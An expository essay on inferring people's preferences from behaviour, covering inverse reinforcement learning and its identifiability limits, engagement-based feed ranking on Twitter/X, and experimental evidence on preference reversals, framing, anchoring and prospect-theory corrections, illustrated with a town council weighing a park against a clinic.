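Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring aims from sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each step, and a computer searches for the policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation) that collects the most reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The inverse problem is to find the reward function behind somebody's policy. The expected total discounted reward serves as a utility function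 because it ranks whole courses of action.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised all the reward functions that would make it so. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. The early algorithms therefore chose a reward function under which the observed behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin.

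The ambiguity is tolerable if the aim is to build a machine that copies an expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A council's task is harder because it wants to know what Ana values so that it can choose between projects that don't exist yet, and copying her current behaviour won't tell it that.

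Most later methods replace perfect optimality with noisy rationality, in which a person is more likely to take an action the more reward it leads to. This is the logit model applied to sequences of actions. It allows only for random mistakes. The mistakes of the smoker who wants to stop aren't random, so fitting the model to her behaviour would suggest that she likes smoking.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

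Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer a person's errors along with their aims from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer then only has to split π into a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π.

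Any reward function will do. For any R we can take the planner that ignores its input and always produces π, and then p(R) = π. So everything the smoker does is compatible with her wanting to smoke, wanting to stop, or caring only about the weather. Three pairs of planner and reward function fit every policy and are plainly useless:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
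| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and produces π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and buys cigarettes by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does and always fails |

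When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Given any pair that fits, a program can recover π by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. But adding a few lines to the program for π produces each of the three pairs in the table, so all three are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

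A sensible account of the smoker needs more information than that, including how strong her cravings are, how much she neglects next month, and which of her purchases count as lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that π doesn't contain this information, because people disagree about what is rational even when they agree about what someone did. These judgements differ between cultures and between individuals, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. If they're right, a preference for simplicity favours the useless pairs.

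Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't reliably identify even the sign of their reward function. If we negate the reward function in the sensible account and have the planner pursue the negative of the reward it is given, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

The obvious fixes don't help much. If we penalise slow programs, degenerate pairs are still among the best. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but we could still meet that requirement by using one of those pairs in half of all situations and another in the rest.

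The result has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the sensible account would be the shortest, though it's hard to see how anyone would design that language without already knowing the sensible account. Second, the claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples and by several thousand years of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even if the conjecture is false, the useless pairs are close to the minimum length, so simplicity would give the sensible account at most a slight advantage.

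The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as approximately rational, that observation can't supply. They give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Perhaps Alice wants his money and has calculated that he probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

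Most of us would settle this by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That method is sensible, but it assumes she acts rationally at those moments. People make such assumptions all the time, and they must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. An observer could write down some of these shared assumptions, such as that people make fewer mistakes when they have time to think, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. Choosing which theory of mistakes to adopt is a separate problem.

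Asking the smoker what she wants doesn't avoid this problem. Telling her friends that she wants to stop is also behaviour, so it is part of π, and some planners make her say it regardless of what she wants. The interview methods in the previous section also rely on a normative assumption, that people try to report their preferences when they answer.

### Which wrong models do little harm?

In practice, researchers don't consider every possible planner. They pick a model of behaviour that they know is wrong and hope it's close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is safe. They suppose that an algorithm with unlimited data fits a reward function using a mistaken model of the person. They then ask whether the inferred function is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, to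 rank all policies in the same order.

The noisily rational model identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Their remaining choices can follow any distribution, not just the one given by the logit formula. The model fails for the smoker because the smoker's most common action is a mistake.

Getting the full ranking of policies right is harder. The noisily rational model guarantees a correct ranking only if nothing in it other than β is wrong. As in the town example, a wrong β rescales Ana's utilities without changing her ranking. But Skalse and Abate's guarantee covers only one person at a time, and the error in the town came from adding utilities across people.

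The model of perfect optimality tolerates no errors. None of the models in common use tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to consequences.

To see why the discount rate γ matters so much, suppose a reward function gives Ben a reward of 900 for entering a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later. If γ is 0.9, the penalty is worth −900 to him when he enters, so the two cancel and he behaves as he would without them. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 therefore can't rule this reward function out. But if Ben's γ is 0.91, the penalty is worth −910, and a machine that adopted this reward function on his behalf would treat each visit as a loss of 10. Both amounts could be scaled up without limit, so however small the error in γ, the resulting loss could outweigh everything Ben cares about.

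In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the error under the standard models isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5. Under the noisily rational model, the error also isn't guaranteed to be small when the observed behaviour differs only slightly from the model's predictions.

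That last finding is less alarming than it sounds. Two people with weak and opposite preferences both choose almost at random, so a tiny error in measuring their behaviour can make one look like the other, and this counts as a large error on the scale however weak the preferences were. All of these results also describe the worst case over very wide classes of reward functions. It would be absurd for Ben to want the café payments, and an observer who could exclude such functions in advance might do much better, though that would require another assumption about what people want.

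Experimental results are more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Chan and colleagues, who simulated inference with many of the biases that psychologists have described. Wrong models of behaviour sometimes produced large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. More accurate psychological models are therefore worth having, even though nobody can say in advance how accurate they need to be.

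### What a reply on Twitter means

Social media companies infer preferences from the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet, reply or linger for at least two minutes. The implicit assumption is that people engage with what they want to see.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that Twitter's algorithm would have put at the top, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said for each whether they wanted to see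 tweets like it.

Overall, they liked the algorithm's choices slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its choices of political tweets less (by 0.18). Those political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75) and expressed more partisan hostility (by 0.24). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm was therefore an improvement if judged by people's behaviour, but about neutral if judged by their stated wishes, and worse for politics.

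Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated wishes. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If the aim is to learn what people would judge good on reflection, their stated wishes may also fail to reveal it. However, the pool of tweets was small and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of it, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

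A later study suggests that people's replies mislead the algorithm about what they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 personal values and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the mismatch showed up mainly in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate influence on the feed. People were replying to posts that made them angry, and the algorithm counted this as interest. The study was observational, so it can't establish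 that the replies caused the mismatch.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the company had known about the problem and had since changed the ranking. It now gives predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post comes from a friend, which Bier said had cut rage-inducing posts by an order of magnitude. X couldn't have inferred this change from users' replies alone, because someone there had to decide that arguing with a stranger doesn't mean a user wants to see more posts like that.

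## How much do answers depend on how the question is put?

If Ana has a single utility function, any two sound methods of measuring it should agree, apart from random error. Economists call this procedural invariance, and experimenters test it by presenting the same options to people in two ways. The answers usually differ, though some of the most famous differences were smaller when other researchers repeated the experiments.

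### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. In the first of three experiments, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

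No utility function ranks one bet both above and below another. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downwards, usually too little, so the $16 pulls up the price of the riskier bet. This doesn't happen when people choose between the bets. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they then repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and found the reversals there too.

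Economists were suspicious of the psychologists' work, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) Grether and Plott tried to discredit it as applied to economics. They removed every flaw they could think of from the experiments. Students with no money at stake put a higher price on the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they chose the safer one. When their earnings depended on their answers, the figure was 70%. According to Collins and James (2015), later experimenters reduced the reversals, but only by having people set prices in a market with other bidders, which no longer measures one person alone.

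Random error can produce part of this pattern by itself. Suppose everyone thinks a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $30 is worth $12, and we offer them a sure $10 instead. When they price the lottery, their answers scatter around $12 with a standard deviation of $2, so 16% of them price it below $10. When they choose, their judgement is noisier, with a standard deviation of $4, so 31% take the $10. Choosing seems to make people more cautious, even though their preferences haven't changed. If the sure amount were $14, the gap would reverse, because 84% would price the lottery below $14 but only 69% would take the $14.

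O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which gaps noise could account for and checked them against 747 past experiments. In 70–80% of these, people looked more cautious when choosing. But even under their strictest assumptions about noise, the researchers could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of experiments from the older literature and 12% of a newer set.

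The newer experiments recorded choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a sharper test. That test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. But in roughly half of the groups, pricing made people more cautious than choosing did. Some of the rejections may be due to the test's assumption that preferences and errors are normally distributed. If the result holds up, an interviewer can't correct for the difference between pricing and choosing by adding a fixed amount of caution to people's prices.

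Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010) found a larger difference in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*. In the fourfold pattern, people seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and avoid it when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. The pattern appeared clearly when participants priced gambles, but when the same people chose between each gamble and its expected value in cash, their decisions were indistinguishable from random choice. Depending on the task, an interviewer could therefore report that Ana likes long shots or that she has no consistent attitude to risk.

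### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme.

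This effect of wording is called framing. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants in total and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

One objection is that the two options aren't described equally fully. The description of the gamble covers everyone, but "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) attribute part of the framing effect to this mismatch. In a 2026 study by DeKay with 1,697 participants, the effect persisted among the 477 who chose between fully described options, so incomplete wording can't be the whole explanation.

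### Anchors and birds

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) gave 55 business students a list of products and asked them to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to pay it. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the bottom fifth offered $16 on average, and those in the top fifth offered $56.

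Almost all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people know roughly how products compare but have little idea what any of them is worth in dollars. If they are right, this is a bigger problem for methods that need a sum of money from each person than for methods that need only a ranking.

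Replications have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects of random anchors on the prices people put on ordinary goods and lotteries. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate effect on average. Anchors probably move prices, but we shouldn't expect prices to triple.

People can also give similar prices for very different quantities. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta how much their households would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. They told different groups that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the implied value per bird fell from 4 cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

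This is called scope insensitivity. One explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and pay according to how they feel about it. Another is that they are buying the satisfaction of helping, which doesn't depend much on the number of birds. Critics blame the survey, because it also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and those descriptions sound much more alike than the numbers do. The economist Richard Carson's 1997 review found that most surveys that tested for scope got higher payments for larger benefits. But any increase counts as passing that test, however small, and a clinic that treats ten times as many patients should presumably be worth a good deal more than a few extra dollars.

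### Buyers, sellers and imaginary money

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let them sell to the others. Since the mugs were assigned at random, about half of the 22 should have been sold. In each of four rounds of trading, only one to four were. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 or less. The students had just traded tokens with fixed cash values at about the predicted rate, so they understood how the market worked.

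A gap between what people will pay and what they will accept isn't always a bias. Ben can't pay more for the clinic than he has, but he could demand any amount of compensation for losing it. A budget hardly limits what people will pay for a mug. Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected that students misunderstood the procedure, and when the researchers added practice rounds and anonymity, the gap for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) used the same procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but did find one for lotteries.

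The choice between buying and selling prices therefore affects how people appear to feel about risk. Holt and Laury point out in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* that a high selling price for a lottery implies that its owner likes the risk, and a low buying price implies that the buyer dislikes it. An interviewer who asked Ana for both prices would conclude that she both likes and dislikes the risk in the same gamble.

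Most surveys about public projects collect no money. Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995) asked one group of people whether they would buy an electric juicer at a stated price, and 41% said yes. When they offered the juicer for real to another group, 11% bought it. The gap is usually smaller. Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared hypothetical with real payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real of 1.35, though a few very large ratios raised the average to about 2.6.

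An interviewer's presence also affects answers. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Leggett and colleagues (2003) asked visitors to Fort Sumter, a historic site in South Carolina, what they would pay for their visit. Visitors who answered an interviewer face to face gave sums 23–29% higher than those who filled in the form themselves. This differs from misreporting to sway the council's decision, since the visitors could gain only the interviewer's good opinion. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed three decades of experiments that let people answer sensitive questions without revealing their individual answers, and found that the bias was typically less than 10 percentage points. A bias of that size is enough to change the result of a close vote but not to account for a large majority.

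### What higher stakes do

If these effects occur because people don't bother to think, larger payments should reduce them. Holt and Laury offered people ten choices between a fairly safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the expected payment would take the safer lottery four times. Participants took it 5.2 times on average, 6.0 times when the real prizes were 20 times larger, and 7.2 times when they were 90 times larger. With imaginary prizes 90 times larger, they took it 5.3 times.

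Critics said the original experiment exaggerated the increase in caution because everyone had faced the small prizes before the large ones. Holt and Laury repeated the experiment without that order and still found an increase. Their results are a good reason to use real money, but they don't show that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, since people could want to be more cautious with larger sums.

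Tasks with a correct answer are a better test of whether effort improves answers. Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for good performance on tasks involving well-known biases, including anchoring. The students took about 40% longer, but their answers improved little or not at all.

### The same pattern without any risk

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) argues that much of the behavior researchers have attributed to risk attitudes is a reaction to difficult questions. Participants saw sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the "mirror" version, the participant would get the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, a participant's attitude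 to risk can't justify valuing it at any other amount.

People undervalued it anyway. On average, they valued mirrors too low when most boxes were full and too high when few were, and they did the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, was 80% as strong. Participants who showed these two patterns most strongly in one version also tended to show them most strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.62). When Oprea used students and five times the money, the fourfold pattern weakened in both versions, and the mirror figures fell to 82% for the fourfold pattern and 54% for loss aversion.

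Oprea concludes that the lottery answers are mostly mistakes, which fits Harbaugh and colleagues' finding that the fourfold pattern appeared in the more complicated of their two tasks. If so, a council that wants to serve its residents shouldn't build those mistakes into its decisions.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and still showed the fourfold pattern for lotteries. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, had valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25.

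He also explained how careless answers could create the fourfold pattern. Suppose 60% of people correctly value the 90-box mirror at $22.50, and the other 40% pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is $18.50, and the group seems to undervalue the mirror. For a mirror with 10 full boxes, worth $2.50, the overall average is $6.50, and the group seems to overvalue it. In both cases the median is correct. The errors don't cancel because the scale has more room on one side of the right answer than on the other.

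Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected to the use of medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors still followed the fourfold pattern, and errors with mirrors still predicted answers about lotteries. About three-quarters of departures from the expected value fit the pattern's direction. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them.

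The reply shows that some people who passed the questions still made mistakes, but it doesn't show what kind. Random answers would also depart from the expected value mostly in the direction of the pattern, for the reason Simonsohn gave. Someone who answers carelessly in one version is also likely to do so in the other. This is a problem for defenders of the older experiments too, since careless answers could have inflated the pattern there. Oprea and Simonsohn agree that researchers have paid too little attention to this problem, but disagree about how much it matters.

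Larger experiments have since supported the critics on one point. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran several experiments with more than 4,000 participants in total. In the main one, they asked people to spell out what each option would pay. In 12% of the riskless tasks, people described the payment as uncertain. They chose the apparently "safe" option 71% of the time when they made this error and 53% of the time when they didn't, where 50% would indicate no aversion to risk. In the tasks that did involve risk, they chose the safe option 74% of the time.

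Because Oprea had used a different display, Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version closer to his. When reminded that the riskless tasks involved no risk, people chose the "safe" option in 53% of those tasks and 76% of the risky ones. Inattention doesn't explain the difference, because people who made no comprehension errors were slightly more cautious about real risks than people who made some.

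So caution over modest sums seems to be more than a reaction to complexity. The experiments didn't test the fourfold pattern, though. The case for treating a liking for long shots as a preference is weaker, because Harbaugh and colleagues didn't find that liking in simple choices. People who understand a lottery perfectly may still choose badly, and Bernheim and colleagues warn that their method misses many mistakes even in riskless tasks, where mistakes are easy to identify.

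Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, argue that a bias need not be a mistake. On their account, the brain represents quantities imprecisely and compensates by relying on what it expects. Someone with only a vague impression of what a bet is worth should therefore move their estimate towards what such bets are usually worth. This makes them overvalue poor bets and undervalue good ones, but it may be the best anyone can do with a vague impression. It would also make answers depend on the other questions in the interview, since those affect what the person expects.

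### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A council interested only in the town's total can tolerate errors that cancel across residents. Suppose the town has 3,000 residents, 1,000 each like Ana, Ben and Cara. The true average utility is 6.67 for the park and 4.67 for the clinic. If every answer contains an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 units, the error in each average has a standard deviation of 10/√3,000, or about 0.18, so the park will almost certainly come out ahead. With only three residents, that standard deviation would be 5.8, and the result would be close to chance.

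Suppose that every resident adds 3 units to the clinic because supporting it sounds public-spirited. The clinic's average rises to 7.67, above the park's, and interviewing more residents doesn't correct the error. Similar shared biases can come from the way a question is framed, from asking for a selling price when the council needs a buying price, and from people's generosity with imaginary money. If the bias raised every project's average by 3 units, the ranking would stay the same, but the council would still overestimate how much the residents would pay for the winner.

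When each person has a different random anchor, much of the effect on individuals cancels out in the group's average. But two-digit numbers average about 50, and $50 was more than most of the business students would pay for anything on the list, so even random anchors may have raised the group's average. If the council prints a suggested contribution of $50 on every form, all the residents have the same anchor, so its effects don't cancel out.

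Careless answers cancel out only if they're as likely to be too high as too low. On a scale from 0 to 100, if 40% of people answer at random, a project that everyone would rate 90 averages 74, and one that everyone would rate 10 averages 26. The ranking of projects stays the same if all groups are equally careless. If the residents like Ana are more careless than the others, their average ratings move closer together and they lose influence over the total, as the distractible Ana did when an observer watched her choices.

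## Can the biases be corrected, and is there a true preference beneath them?

To remove an error that all the residents share, the council would have to correct their answers. Such errors can affect important decisions. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites an earlier study in which the utility of one state of health ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on how the researchers measured it. Curing someone would gain 0.52 QALYs a year on the lowest figure and 0.20 on the highest, so the choice of method could decide whether a health service pays for the cure.

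### Correcting answers with a formula

If we know how a bias works, we can try to calculate what someone would have answered without it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, did this for lottery questions. They used prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and two biases affect their choices:

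- Loss aversion: a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size, where λ is usually above 1.
- Probability weighting: a probability p counts as w(p), the distortion that the tradeoff method was designed to get round.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed the weighting formula

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 means no distortion. In 1992 they estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and a median λ of 2.25. The γ for gains is what makes a probability of 0.5 count as 0.42.

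Suppose a patient's answer to the standard gamble is an 80% chance of full health, which gives their illness a utility of 0.80. According to prospect theory, though, the patient takes their present state as the reference point. If its utility is u, full health is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. At the point of indifference the two balance:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u,

and therefore

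u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

With the median estimates, the 80% chance of recovery counts as 0.607 and the 20% chance of death as 0.257. The corrected utility is 0.607 / (0.607 + 2.25 × 0.257), or about 0.51. Correcting for probability weighting alone would give 0.70, so loss aversion accounts for most of the change. The patient held out for 80% largely because they feared losing the life they had, so the uncorrected utility of 0.80 overstates how satisfied they were with their health.

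Certainty-equivalent questions need a different correction. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's data suggested that people who adjust the sure outcome take death as their reference point, so every other outcome counts as a gain and λ drops out. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

### Five ways to value one illness

A harder test is whether the corrections reconcile more than two methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues recruited 65 economics students at the University of Murcia and used a different method in each of five sessions, at least a week apart. The students valued two states of ill health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. The milder state involved moderate pain and anxiety and some problems with walking and self-care. These are the results for 38 years in that state:

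| What the student adjusted | Median answer | Utility under expected utility | Utility under prospect theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of 38 healthy years that is as good as 38 years ill | 72% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Years ill that are as good as a 72% chance of 38 healthy years | 42 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Healthy years that, at a 72% chance, are as good as 38 years ill | 46 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Chance of 38 healthy years that is as good as a 35% chance of 38 years ill | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
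| Healthy years that, at a 35% chance, are as good as a 35% chance of 38 years ill | 18 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In every gamble, the other outcome was death. Where the table shows a fixed 72% chance, the researchers instead used each student's own first answer. The utilities come from applying each theory to the median answers. These calculations use Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for prospect theory and assume that every year adds the same utility.

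Someone who maximised expected utility would have answered 38 years to both questions with the 72% chance. The students' answers were higher, and the five utilities differ by as much as 0.4. The correction brings four of them to between 0.44 and 0.53 but raises the fifth to 0.70. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, people greatly overweight a 17% chance, and these students apparently didn't.

The researchers then looked for the values of γ and λ, and the curvature of utility over years of life, that brought each student's five results closest together. Of the 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, across both illnesses and all three durations, 44 showed a statistically significant difference under expected utility, 33 with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and 15 with the fitted values. Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because the fitted version had more freedom to match the data.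 In the working-paper version, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005), a fitted theory with probability weighting but no loss aversion left 40 significant differences, so loss aversion seems to matter a lot. None of the theories explained why students wanted 46 healthy years where 38 should have been enough.

The correction is also hard to apply to one person. The estimates of λ for individual students varied widely, with the middle half typically spanning about 1.5. If the other estimates stay fixed, the corrected utility for the patient who answered 80% falls from 0.61 to 0.44 as λ rises from 1.5 to 3.

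The bigger difficulty is that nobody has an independent measure of the students' utilities. As Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between methods suggests that a theory is closer to people's true preferences but doesn't prove it. The formula also treats all loss aversion as error, but a patient who dreads losing the life they have might reasonably want their doctor to consider that dread.

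### Choices that survive a change of wording

Some economists try to draw conclusions about welfare without a detailed model of people's errors. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking one option above another only if the person prefers it however the choice is presented.

In another version of the coffee mug experiment, the researchers asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it for those sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Suppose one student would give both valuations, depending on which group she was in. On Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the mug is better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but it has no ranking against $5. They also suggest discarding choices people make when they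 are unable to pay attention or process the information, but that would narrow the gap only if we could show that one of the two prices came from such a lapse.

The criterion has a practical problem too, because outside a laboratory we rarely see the same person choose under several descriptions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work with groups instead. In their example, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck make three main assumptions:

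1. The customers under the two policies are otherwise alike.
2. Nobody goes against the default just because it is the default.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what they choose.

So 40% of customers would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who ignore the default, 40/75 or about 53% prefer to share. For the whole population, we can only say that between 40% and 65% prefer to share, because we can't infer what the 25% who follow the default want from their choices.

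Narrowing that range requires comparing people who ignore the default with those who follow it. Researchers can adjust for observable differences such as age. They can also vary something that affects people's attention but not their preferences, such as time pressure. Goldin and Reck applied their approach to a workplace pension that enrolled some employees by default. A sizable majority of the employees who ignored the default preferred to enrol. But employees' preferences were strongly related to their sensitivity to the default, so Goldin and Reck could not assume that the rest wanted the same thing. They conclude that, under plausible assumptions, most employees preferred to be in the plan, though those likely to leave the firm within two years disproportionately preferred not to be.

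The assumption that nobody defies the default matters because defiers can hide the default's effect on other people. Suppose 20% of the internet company's customers always share their data, 30% never do, 25% follow the default and 25% defy it. Then 45% share under either policy, and the default appears to have no effect. If all the followers and defiers actually prefer to share, 70% of customers prefer sharing even though 55% refuse under either policy. The third assumption can also fail, since a customer who has misunderstood what the company does with the data may make the same mistake whichever box they have to tick.

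### Letting people change their minds

We could also show people their inconsistencies and let them decide what to change. Savage did this with his own choices. In a version of Allais's problem with larger prizes, he made the usual inconsistent choices, taking a sure $500,000 but then preferring a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from a hundred tickets and saw that in each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same under both options. On the other 11 tickets, both choices were between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and considered that he had corrected an error.

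*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether other people would do the same. The 110 participants, mostly students, saw six rules of consistent choice, including transitivity and independence. They could let each rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves. About 85% accepted the typical rule. Only about 10% accepted a reversed version, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A", so most people weren't simply agreeing with everything they saw.

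The participants then chose between lotteries the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't (30% of the time against 24%). Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the researchers pointed this out and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts with the six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

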